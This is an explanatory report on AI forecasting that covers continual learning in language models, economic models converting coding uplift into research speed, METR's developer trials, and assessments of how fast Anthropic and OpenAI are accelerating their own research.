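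A user can write down the lessons for the next session, but Patel considers notes a poor substitute for practice. He imagines teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next one written instructions about what went wrong. Nobody would learn to play that way, however good the instructions became. Summaries of long sessions have a similar weakness. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, often undid an improvement that Patel had worked out with it, because the summary left out the reason for the change. A company can also train a model further on a particular job, but someone must first build exercises for each part of it.

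Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped in June 2025, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. Trenton Bricken of Anthropic had argued that even if progress stopped, companies could automate white-collar jobs within five years by collecting data on each task.

Patel gave two dates on which he would accept an even bet:

- **2028** for an AI that does a small business's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent manager could in a week. It would have to find receipts on different websites and email people for missing invoices.
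- **2032** for an AI that learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. After six months, an AI video editor would understand Patel's preferences and audience as well as a human editor would.

To explain the first date, Patel compared AI's use of computers in 2025 to the language skills of GPT-2, an OpenAI model released four years before GPT-4. He expected slow progress because there is little data on people using computers, and because an AI may have to work for hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded. For the second date, he saw no obvious way to add online learning to existing models, but thought seven years might be enough to find one. He expected very rapid change after that, because copies of an AI could pool what they learned in different jobs.

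In December 2025, Patel added an argument based on AI companies' spending on practice environments, where models learned to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He reasoned that this spending would be pointless if AI could soon learn such skills on the job, and that if it couldn't, AGI was not close. He accepted that for common tools, teaching a skill once is cheaper than having every copy learn it, but thought that most jobs also require skills specific to one workplace. He described a biologist who had to decide whether dots on a slide were macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. But a laboratory can't set up a new training process for every such small task, and Patel thinks workers face a hundred of them a day.

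Patel now predicted that companies would release an early form of continual learning in 2026, but that it might take another 5 to 10 years to reach human level.

### How a model can retain what it learns

A language model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The weights normally stay fixed after release, so a user's correction affects only the context window, the text the model can consider at one time. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy compared the weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and the context window to working memory. Patel illustrated the difference with Meta's Llama 3. The model's weights hold about 0.07 bits for each token it read in training, but it stores about 320 kilobytes for each token in its context window, roughly 35 million times as much.

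*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of AI agents, uses a formula that covers all the ways of learning from experience:

(new weights, new stored state) = U(weights, stored state, experience)

The stored state is everything the system keeps outside the weights, such as notes, and U is the procedure that turns experience into changes. When the weights are fixed, only the stored state can change.

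The simplest way for a model to learn on the job is to keep everything in its context window. A reader of Patel's June essay who works on this problem pointed out three difficulties. Each new token takes more computation to produce as the context grows. The text that a software engineer sees in a career might be a million times too long for a window of a million tokens. And the first few examples help a model a lot, but later ones add little.

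Another method is retrieval, in which the system saves notes or documents and puts the relevant ones in its context window when needed. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares this to the film *Memento*, whose main character tattoos clues on his body because he cannot form new memories.

A company can instead fine-tune the model, which means training it further so that its weights change. But the same weights support many skills, and adjusting them for a new task can damage older ones. Researchers described this problem, now called catastrophic forgetting, in 1989. Engineers can reduce it by mixing old training data with the new, or by training a small set of extra weights and leaving the rest unchanged. According to the publication Transformer, the extra weights can correct what a model already does but can't teach it an unrelated field. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning,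 considers forgetting "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He has co-founded a company to build agents that keep learning.

Updating weights also has practical drawbacks. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) notes that every update requires a new round of safety tests. And if a model learned from every user, malicious users could teach it to misbehave.

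### Replies to Patel

In a reply that Dwarkesh Podcast published beneath the June essay, Kokotajlo put a 50% chance on flexible online learning by the end of 2028. He agreed with most of the essay, but expected AI to speed up the search for a solution. Research on algorithms would accelerate once AI could code better than the best engineers, and again when AI took over the rest of the research. An invention that seemed likely to come in 2032 might then come later in the same year that AI automated coding. Kokotajlo also expected the first versions of online learning to be clumsy. In *AI 2027*, the leading company retrains its model every week and then every day, increasingly on data from real jobs.

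Kokotajlo and Patel disagreed about whether AI can do original research without first being able to learn on the job. Patel replied in December that an AI without a child's ability to learn was very unlikely to solve a problem that had occupied people for most of a century. He added that if companies expected to automate research first, they would not need to teach their models to make PowerPoint slides. By November 2026 he had largely accepted Kokotajlo's view. A lack of research taste may also limit AI's ability to do original research.

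In a February 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Amodei argued that broad training and learning within the context window might be enough for powerful AI, without a separate solution for learning on the job. He noted that a person would need days or weeks to read a million tokens. He also noted that some engineers at Anthropic no longer wrote any code, and that users of Claude Code seldom complained that it lacked a year's experience at their company. Patel replied that programming is unusual because the existing code records much of what a newcomer has to learn. Amodei thought an AI video editor could make up for the lack of such a record by studying old episodes, past edits and audience reactions, and by asking the staff questions. He gave roughly even odds that AI would match a human editor with six months' experience within one to three years, or between early 2027 and early 2029.

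Greenblatt argued that the training methods companies already use could do much of what Patel wanted. In his view, people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. This is similar to reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that leads to success. AI is worse at judging its own work and learns less from each example, but Greenblatt saw these as differences of degree that were shrinking. A company can also compensate by training AI on far more experience than one person ever has, then giving the resulting skill to every copy. Greenblatt therefore expected full automation of AI research before AI could learn from as few examples as the best people do.

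Company-wide retraining works best for skills that many customers need. It helps less with one laboratory's peculiar slides, unless the laboratory has its own version of the model.

### Karpathy's reasons for expecting a decade

In October 2025, Karpathy forecast that agents an employer could hire like an intern were about a decade away. He thought existing agents lacked continual learning, intelligence, skill with computers and the ability to handle images and other media well. After about 15 years of watching predictions in the field, he judged these problems solvable but difficult, and he chose a decade by intuition rather than calculation.

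Karpathy was cautious, partly because people seem to turn the day's experience into lasting memory during sleep, and language models have no equivalent. He imagined a model that would review what had happened, write practice material for itself and train a small set of personal weights on it. But a model asked ten times to reflect on the same chapter gives almost the same answer each time, and training on such repetitive text makes the model worse.

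Karpathy also called reinforcement learning "terrible", though better than what came before. A model may attempt a maths problem a hundred times and solve it three times. Training then strengthens every step of those three attempts, including the wrong turns. A person would think about which steps had helped.

Karpathy's experience with coding agents counted against Kokotajlo's reply. While he was writing nanochat, a compact program for building a chatbot, the agents kept trying to replace his unusual code with the standard version. AI seemed to be worst at code nobody had written before, which is what AI research requires. Karpathy changed his mind about coding agents that December, which weakened this objection, but his points about memory don't depend on it.

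In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Mowshowitz thought a decade was far too long an estimate because AI was already speeding up AI research. He thought the real gap was the number of examples AI needs to learn, and that companies had hardly tried to improve its memory by other means.

### What the research of 2025 and 2026 found

In November 2025, Google researchers published Nested Learning, a design in which some weights change quickly and others slowly, so that a model can learn new things without erasing old ones. Their model did better than standard ones on several tests, but it had at most 1.3 billion weights, a tiny fraction of what leading models have. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the model probably just forgot a little less. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic nevertheless predicted a satisfying solution to continual learning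 in 2026.

Tests published between June and October 2026 give little sign of one. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) gave AI systems series of related problems, such as questions about a database with obscure table names. It measured how much better each system scored than when it started afresh on every problem, as a percentage of the largest possible gain. The best system, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the whole history in its context window, achieved 25.4%. The same model with a notepad achieved 18.2%, and a more elaborate memory system achieved only 8.6% and cost the most. Agents often repeated an early mistake even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong. These results support Patel's doubts about notes, but they show that a long context is a reasonable start.

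Notes worked better for Tablan and colleagues, whose company sells a memory system. They tested AI on 97 customer-service tasks at a simulated bank and had it write down a rule for later use after each attempt. An open model from Mistral succeeded 1.6 times as often as without memory when it learned only whether it had succeeded, and 2.6 times as often when it also received the correct actions after a failure. The corrections raised the success rate of the stronger Claude Sonnet 5 from 24.8% to 39.7%. Each model also did better when it read the other's notes. But the AI attempted every task four times, so much of the gain may come from remembering the solution to the same task, whereas an employee must also apply corrections to new cases.

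*AhaBench* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested that directly by teaching models a calculation and then giving them new numbers. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 94% of the new problems when it had an explanation and sample code, but 6% when it had only the answer to the first problem. All seven models showed a large gap. In a separate test with mystery stories, seeing the solutions to six earlier mysteries clearly helped only one of five models. This is a problem for remote work, where a manager may correct a result without explaining how to get it right.

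Notes can even cause a kind of forgetting. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that a lesson from one type of code repair could make an agent worse at other types. With separate notes for each type, the average score rose from 0.713 to 0.816. In a larger set of runs, an agent with one shared set of notes did slightly worse than one without notes.

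*Continual Learning Exam* comes closest to a real job. It has 120 series of five assignments, and an agent has to pass one assignment to reach the next. In the October results, the best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed 23.3% of the series, even with feedback and a second attempt at each assignment. These figures don't show whether AI can learn on the job, because a worker who learned nothing and had a constant 75% chance of passing each assignment would pass 46% of all assignments and complete 24% of the series (0.75⁵). *Continual Learning Exam* notes that measuring the value of memory would require a comparison with agents whose memory is reset before each series.

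All of these systems had fixed weights. In November, Jiajun Fan and colleagues let a model with 27 billion weights edit itself. *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model examined its failures on maths problems and found a pattern in its internal activity that distinguished finished answers from those that ran out of space. It weakened that pattern, and its accuracy on 490 new problems rose by 6.6 percentage points. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Downes (2026) thinks the research may come to be seen as a turning point. But correcting one fault in mathematics is much easier than learning from six months in a job without losing other skills.

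### How a separate requirement changes a forecast

The table illustrates a hypothetical forecast that treats online learning as a separate step AI must complete before it can do remote work. It uses Patel's even-odds dates, with the tax task representing every other ability a remote worker needs. The other probabilities in the second and third columns are invented for illustration.

| By the end of | All other abilities | Online learning | Both, if independent | If online learning has a 50% chance of being necessary |
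|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 50% | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| 2032 | 80% | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| 2036 | 90% | 75% | 68% | 79% |

If the two steps are independent, the chance that AI has completed both is the product of their probabilities. For 2032, that is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. The median for remote work then moves from the end of 2028 to about the middle of 2034, assuming the probability rises evenly between the dates in the table. This is later than the median for either step because a delay in either one delays remote work.

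Someone unsure whether Patel or Amodei is right can average the second and fourth columns. With equal weight on each view, the median is around late summer 2031. The calculation would count online learning twice if the forecaster's date for the other abilities already allowed for it.

Kokotajlo would object to multiplying the probabilities, because he thinks progress on other abilities will itself bring online learning. If online learning always came within a year of the other abilities, requiring it would move the median from the end of 2028 to the end of 2029 at the latest.

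## What tenfold research productivity means

Kokotajlo expects automated research to solve problems such as online learning years sooner. Whether that happens depends on how much AI progress speeds up when researchers work faster. Coding uplift, labour uplift and the pace of progress measure different stages of that process, and any one of them can rise tenfold while the other two rise much less.

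### Converting one measure into another

If coding used to take up half of researchers' time and AI helps with nothing else, making coding ten times as fast gives a labour uplift of only 1.8, as long as they keep doing the same mix of work. But researchers who can get code faster will probably use more of it, for example to try more versions of an experiment. The Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics, allows for this and gives a labour uplift of √10, or about 3.2. With this formula, coding would have to become 100 times as fast to give a labour uplift of ten on its own.

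Faster researchers still need computing power to test their ideas. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt combines the two as follows:

speed of algorithmic progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Here "labour" is the labour uplift, and "compute" is the computing power for experiments relative to the starting level. Ten times as much of both makes algorithms improve ten times as fast. If compute stays the same, a labour uplift of 10 makes them improve about 3.5 times as fast. Doubling the speed takes an uplift of about 3.5, and a tenfold speed-up takes about 66. If labour stays the same, a tenfold speed-up takes about 167 times as much compute.

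The rule covers only progress in algorithms. AI also improves because companies use more computing power to train each new model, and Greenblatt thinks this accounts for about a third of progress. If that third continues at its usual speed, the overall pace is two-thirds of the algorithmic speed plus one-third of the usual speed. The table applies both steps with compute for experiments unchanged.

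| Labour uplift | Speed of algorithmic progress | Overall pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 3.5 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 5.3 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| 66 | 10 | 7 |
| 130 | 14.5 | 10 |

The coding uplift of ten in the first example would therefore raise the overall pace by only about 60%.

Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents but finds it somewhat plausible that they are 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute, or the reverse. A tenfold labour uplift would raise the overall pace by a factor of 3.7 in the first case and 1.7 in the second.

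The rule also describes a single moment and ignores that discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, which Cotra takes into account. Cotra estimates that algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If labour and compute matter equally, this takes a labour uplift of four to nine (the squares of two and three). But faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore estimates an uplift of about ten after several months of doubled progress, compared with Greenblatt's 5.3 at the outset.

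Statements about productivity often refer to other measures. An employee might estimate how much longer last week's tasks would have taken without AI, which overstates the labour uplift if many of those tasks were worth doing only because AI made them quick. Another might compare AI to having ten times as many colleagues, which Redwood Research considers much less valuable than having the same staff work ten times as fast.

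### Kwa's estimate for Anthropic

Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out Anthropic's labour uplift from the amount of code its staff produce. In the second quarter of 2026, the average contributor merged eight times as much code per day into the company's software as in 2021–2024. Kwa's simplest model is a Cobb-Douglas function:

research output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If AI helps only with coding, the labour uplift is 8^β. Kwa sets β at 0.5, roughly the median of what people consider reasonable when asked, and gets √8, or about 2.8.

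This formula assumes that code can replace other work to a certain degree. If the two are like left and right shoes, more code is of little use without more of everything else. If they are like butter and margarine, researchers can do well with much more of one and less of the other. Kwa therefore repeats the calculation with a constant-elasticity model, in which a number called σ (sigma) measures how easily one kind of work substitutes for the other. A σ of 0 means that research needs both in fixed proportions, and a σ of 1 gives the Cobb-Douglas formula. If g is the coding uplift and U the labour uplift, then:

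U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

increase in code = g^σ ÷ U^(σ−1)

If the increase in code is held at eightfold, each value of σ implies a coding uplift, a labour uplift and a share of time that researchers now spend on coding.

| σ | Coding uplift | Time now spent on coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
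| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The labour uplift barely changes because two effects nearly cancel out. When substitution is hard, extra code adds little, so researchers spend less time coding and have many more hours for other work. If they still produce eight times as much code, AI must have made them extremely fast at it. When substitution is easy, researchers spend nearly all their time coding. Part of the increase in code then comes from longer hours, so AI must have sped up coding by less.

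The cancellation is partly luck, because it works best when code output rises by a factor of about 7.4 (e²), which is close to eight. The share of time spent on coding, β, affects the uplift much more than σ does. The simple formula gives an uplift of 1.9 if β is 0.3 instead of 0.5, and 4.3 if β is 0.7. Kwa acknowledges that a fuller analysis should vary β.

The eightfold increase is also evidence against the idea that researchers need code and other work in fixed proportions. If they did, and divided their time sensibly, code output could at most have doubled, however fast coding became. Kwa considers values of σ below 0.5 implausible because they would mean researchers were coding more than 23 times as fast and spending less than 17% of their time on it.

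AI may also help less with high-stakes code than with low-stakes code. Kwa tests the effect of this by assuming a much smaller speed-up there. For example, if AI makes low-stakes coding 23 times as fast, it makes high-stakes coding only 2.8 times as fast. Under this assumption, the labour uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. Kwa's overall estimate is about 2.5.

### Weak points of the estimate

An eightfold increase in lines of code may overstate the increase in working software. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers who were allowed to use AI wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines per task. Kwa takes 1.83 as a rough central figure from that trial. If Anthropic's code has become longer by that factor, the true increase in code is about 4.4-fold and the labour uplift is 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa doubts that longer code explains much more than this. AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code in late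 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the old level, and output has more than tripled since then without AI's style becoming much wordier.

Some of the new code may also do little for research. Kwa's colleagues at METR now build things they would never have written by hand, such as a diagram of how the tasks in a project depend on each other. The model already assumes that additional code is worth less and less, but it also assumes that researchers divide their time to advance research as much as possible. They may instead write code because it has become fun. People can also misjudge whether AI helps them. Developers in the METR trial thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

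Nate Rush, a colleague who commented on a draft, agreed that a twofold uplift was plausible but thought Kwa relied too heavily on one measure. Rush argued that if AI's code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic is producing only about 2.5 times as much real code. Kwa's simplest formula would then give an uplift of 1.6. Neither of Rush's assumptions is extreme, so the code count alone can't establish that the uplift is above two.

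Other errors would make the estimate too low. Kwa assumes that AI gives no help with reading, planning or interpreting results. If AI made this work 1.3 times as fast, the uplift would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

Kwa also uses Greenblatt's rule to estimate that an uplift of 2.8 makes algorithmic progress 1.77 times as fast, and expects its speed to double at an uplift of about 3.5. With Greenblatt's allowance for larger training runs, overall progress would be about 1.5 times as fast as normal, and doubling its speed would take an uplift of 5.3. Kwa's estimate is therefore consistent with Anthropic's statement in April that AI was still "well short" of doubling the company's overall progress.

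### Whether computing power limits the gain

All these conversions assume that additional labour remains useful even if computing power for experiments doesn't increase. Many AI researchers doubt this. In the interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, most of them named the time it takes to run experiments as the main limit on progress if AI labour were abundant. One said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for computing power.

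The opposing argument is that researchers with more time can save compute by choosing their experiments better or running a small experiment in place of a large one. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far this is possible. They looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between staff and research compute from 2014 to 2024, as compute became cheaper relative to wages. If companies respond to cheaper compute by buying much more of it per employee, compute and staff are probably good substitutes.

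Whitfill and Wu's first model gave a σ of 2.58, meaning that labour can easily replace compute. Their second model counted the large experiments a company could run, since experiments must grow along with the largest AI models. It gave a σ of about zero, meaning that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The data can't show which model is right. There were only 27 observations, and for lack of better figures Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. This implies that the number of large experiments never changed, which could badly distort the second result.

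In November 2026, METR found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that training compute had not grown any faster than before. Davidson concludes that this evidence counts against the most extreme version of the bottleneck view, on which extra labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster. A few days earlier, Davidson had written that the evidence ruled out strong versions of that view. In the revised text, Davidson was more cautious and described only a minor change of opinion about the bottleneck. Compute could still stop the acceleration at several times today's pace.

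A rough calculation illustrates why a doubled pace settles so little. It puts Greenblatt's weights for labour and compute into a constant-elasticity formula and keeps compute fixed:

- If σ is 0.5, the overall pace can never rise above 1.8 times normal, even with unlimited labour. A doubling caused by labour alone would rule this out.
- If σ is 0.7, the pace can rise to about 4.6 times normal, and a labour uplift of ten produces a pace of 2.1.
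- If σ is 1, as in Greenblatt's rule, there is no upper limit, and a labour uplift of 5.3 is enough to double the pace.

The second and third cases imply very different futures once AI can do all the research, but an outsider who knows only that the pace has doubled can't tell them apart without a reliable measure of the labour uplift.

The doubling may not have come from labour alone. A company divides its computing power between training and experiments, and the share for experiments may have grown faster than before. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that Anthropic had a strong incentive to increase that share in proportion to the labour uplift, because faster researchers have more ideas to test. On that assumption, AI's share of the acceleration falls from METR's estimate of 80% to less than half, and the labour uplift could also be much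 smaller. Under Greenblatt's rule, an uplift of 2.5 would double the overall pace if the company also had 2.5 times as much compute for experiments as it would otherwise have had. Cotra's estimate that Anthropic may have reached the tenfold labour milestone assumes that compute did not grow faster.

Davidson also says that some improvements to algorithms may work only in larger models. Progress could then slow if companies couldn't keep increasing the computing power they use for training, however many AI researchers they had.

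Even at a doubled pace, progress will keep accelerating by itself only if each improvement in AI raises research productivity enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of new discoveries. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimated in September that for this to happen, a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI, would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They put the actual figure at about 9% since the launch of coding agents, but thought it was rising. Davidson now thinks that each gain in ability adds much more research labour than previously expected, which would bring the figure closer to the 15% threshold.

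More data may not end the dispute. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where some experts expected AI to remove one obstacle after another, while others expected the tasks AI could not do to hold back the rest. Both groups could explain away contrary evidence. For example, someone who expects a bottleneck can always say it has not yet taken effect. Figures on experiment compute would at least test Tadepalli's assumption, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publish how they allocate their computing power.

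## How much AI speeds up research today

Nobody has directly measured the labour uplift at an AI company. That would require a company to take AI away from some staff for months and compare their results with their colleagues'. Researchers instead rely on trials with individual programmers, staff surveys, records of what AI agents accomplish, and benchmark scores. Their estimates range from a few per cent to twelvefold, largely because these methods measure different things.

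### METR's trials with software developers

METR ran its first randomised trial from February to June 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers believed AI had made them faster. The random assignment prevented them from skewing the result by saving AI for easy tasks. But the trial covered only early-2025 tools and developers who knew their code very well.

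METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, and warned readers not to rely on them. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, AI reduced the time they needed by 18%, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, the reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect. An 18% reduction means working about 1.2 times as fast, and even a 38% reduction, the most favourable end of that interval, means working only 1.6 times as fast.

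These estimates are probably too low because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their tasks without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made taking part less attractive. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks from the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI.

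An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take 5 hours each without AI and 4.5 hours with it. The other two take 20 hours each without AI and 2 hours with it. AI cuts the total from 80 hours to 40, so the developer works twice as fast. If the developer keeps the two large tasks out of the trial, the measured time saving will be only 10%. One participant described holding back tasks that would take AI 2 hours and a person 20.

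METR also noticed some smaller problems. One developer finished none of the tasks they had to do without AI. If others tended to abandon the longest of these tasks, the remaining ones would make work without AI look quicker than it is. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running and struggled to say how long the original task had taken. AI also changed which tasks people attempted and how much documentation they wrote, so the hours saved may not match the value gained.

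METR thinks selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the error. But the missing people may be the ones who get the most out of AI. METR is considering shorter and better-paid trials, and trials in which it chooses the tasks. It could also have each developer use AI for all tasks or none. That would stop developers from holding back tasks they don't want to do by hand, but even fewer AI enthusiasts would agree to take part.

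A trial without these problems would still provide little evidence of how much AI speeds up research at AI companies. Their researchers also choose experiments and interpret results, and they can use unreleased models on budgets that no open-source developer has.

### What Anthropic's staff report

Surveys can cover a person's whole job, but people are bad at answering complicated questions about quantities. METR (2026) acknowledged this when it published its own survey of AI use in May, and called surveys a flawed but useful complement to other evidence. METR asked respondents about speed and value separately.

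Anthropic's staff have reported growing gains. In a survey about Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, heavy users gave a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3, according to a post shared by wunan, a user of the forum LessWrong. A mean that far above the median suggests a few people reported very large gains. One commenter did not believe the figures, because developers in METR's first trial had badly overestimated how much AI helped them.

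In April 2026 Anthropic gave a figure of 4 for its Mythos model and wrote that this was consistent with its own experience. Redwood Research asked what the figure meant. One straightforward reading was a labour uplift of four, which Greenblatt thought very unlikely.

Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 also relied partly on a staff survey to argue that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. In May, METR objected that the survey provided little evidence about the risk because it had too few respondents, its answer options were too coarse, and its questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More broadly, METR objected that the argument overlooked how much AI might accelerate research before fully automating it. METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests indicated that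 the model could not automate research and nobody had publicly reported that it had.

Counting code avoids the problem of asking people, but can exaggerate the gain in productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company's eightfold increase in code per engineer as "almost certainly an overstatement" of that gain. Kwa tried to correct for this in estimating a labour uplift of about 2.5.

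### What OpenAI's agents complete

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, AI agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in the company's research organisation. Until June, they had worked less than the people did. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. This had risen to $2,400 by the time of a second report in November, and the heaviest users spent up to $23,000, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

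These figures measure how much AI the company uses, not what it gains from it. An agent can spend a day on a dead end, and at list prices that work counts as much as successful work that cost the same. OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments per person in August than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, but OpenAI notes that it had much more computing power too.

The share of tasks that agents complete comes closer to measuring useful work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents, working without help, completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code for inference (running a trained model).

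The time saved at a 46% success rate depends on how long researchers spend instructing the agents and checking their work. Suppose a researcher delegates a series of three-hour tasks, spends half an hour on each giving instructions and checking the result, and redoes every failed task from scratch. At a 23% success rate, the researcher works only 1.07 times as fast as without the agents. At 46%, the researcher works 1.4 times as fast, or 1.9 times if instructions and checking take no time. To work ten times as fast, the researcher could spend an average of only 18 minutes on each task, including time spent repairing failures.

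This calculation leaves out some of the benefits of agents. A failed attempt may still contain useful work or need only a little help to succeed, and agents can do tasks that nobody would otherwise have time for. OpenAI's September report found that people stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Agents still save time on such tasks, but the tasks wouldn't count as completed unaided.

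The success rate also depends on which tasks researchers give to agents. They can keep for themselves the ones they expect an agent to fail, which makes agents look better at research than they are. As agents improve, researchers give them harder tasks, which makes the improvement look smaller. Sorting tasks by how long they would take a person corrects for only part of this, because two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. For the September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was unclear, which may well be harder to do.

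Agents still do little of the work that requires research taste. OpenAI sorted the agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning made up very little of it, although every category had grown since January. People still set the priorities and decided which ideas and results to pursue. The company said that overall progress would probably not keep up with the growth in usage, because the work that is hardest to automate takes up a growing share of researchers' effort.

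### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In its November 2026 assessment, METR measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving and then looked for the reasons. Anthropic had already estimated in its August Risk Report that AI made research significantly faster but did not yet double its speed, as Benzinga (2026) reported. Anthropic had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests were too easy to show further improvement.

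*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of Anthropic's August report put the central estimate of the speedup just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

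METR's team had access to Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and data on AI use. They did not ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models.

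Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to tasks with clear criteria for success. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence on how much AI speeds up research is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score. METR estimated that Anthropic's score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

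The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from METR's choice of models or its assumptions about how the difficulty of test questions varies. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 (almost no change) to 2.9, and Brinsa notes that most of the alternative assumptions about difficulty fitted the data about equally well.

The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. One possible reason, according to METR, is that the index understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make Anthropic's later progress look too fast in the main analysis. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

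Adding Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made a lasting acceleration more plausible. Mowshowitz thinks one could argue from the public models alone that there was a single jump with Mythos and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. METR dated each unreleased model to the day when most employees could use it.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR wrote that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. Mowshowitz infers that the full case for acceleration is stronger than the published one. That may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations,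 and that researchers at both organizations were uncertain how to interpret it.

On METR's independence, Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised the redactions. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable.

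### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. It was confident that the acceleration was not due to training compute growing faster than before. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025.

Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI. In interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

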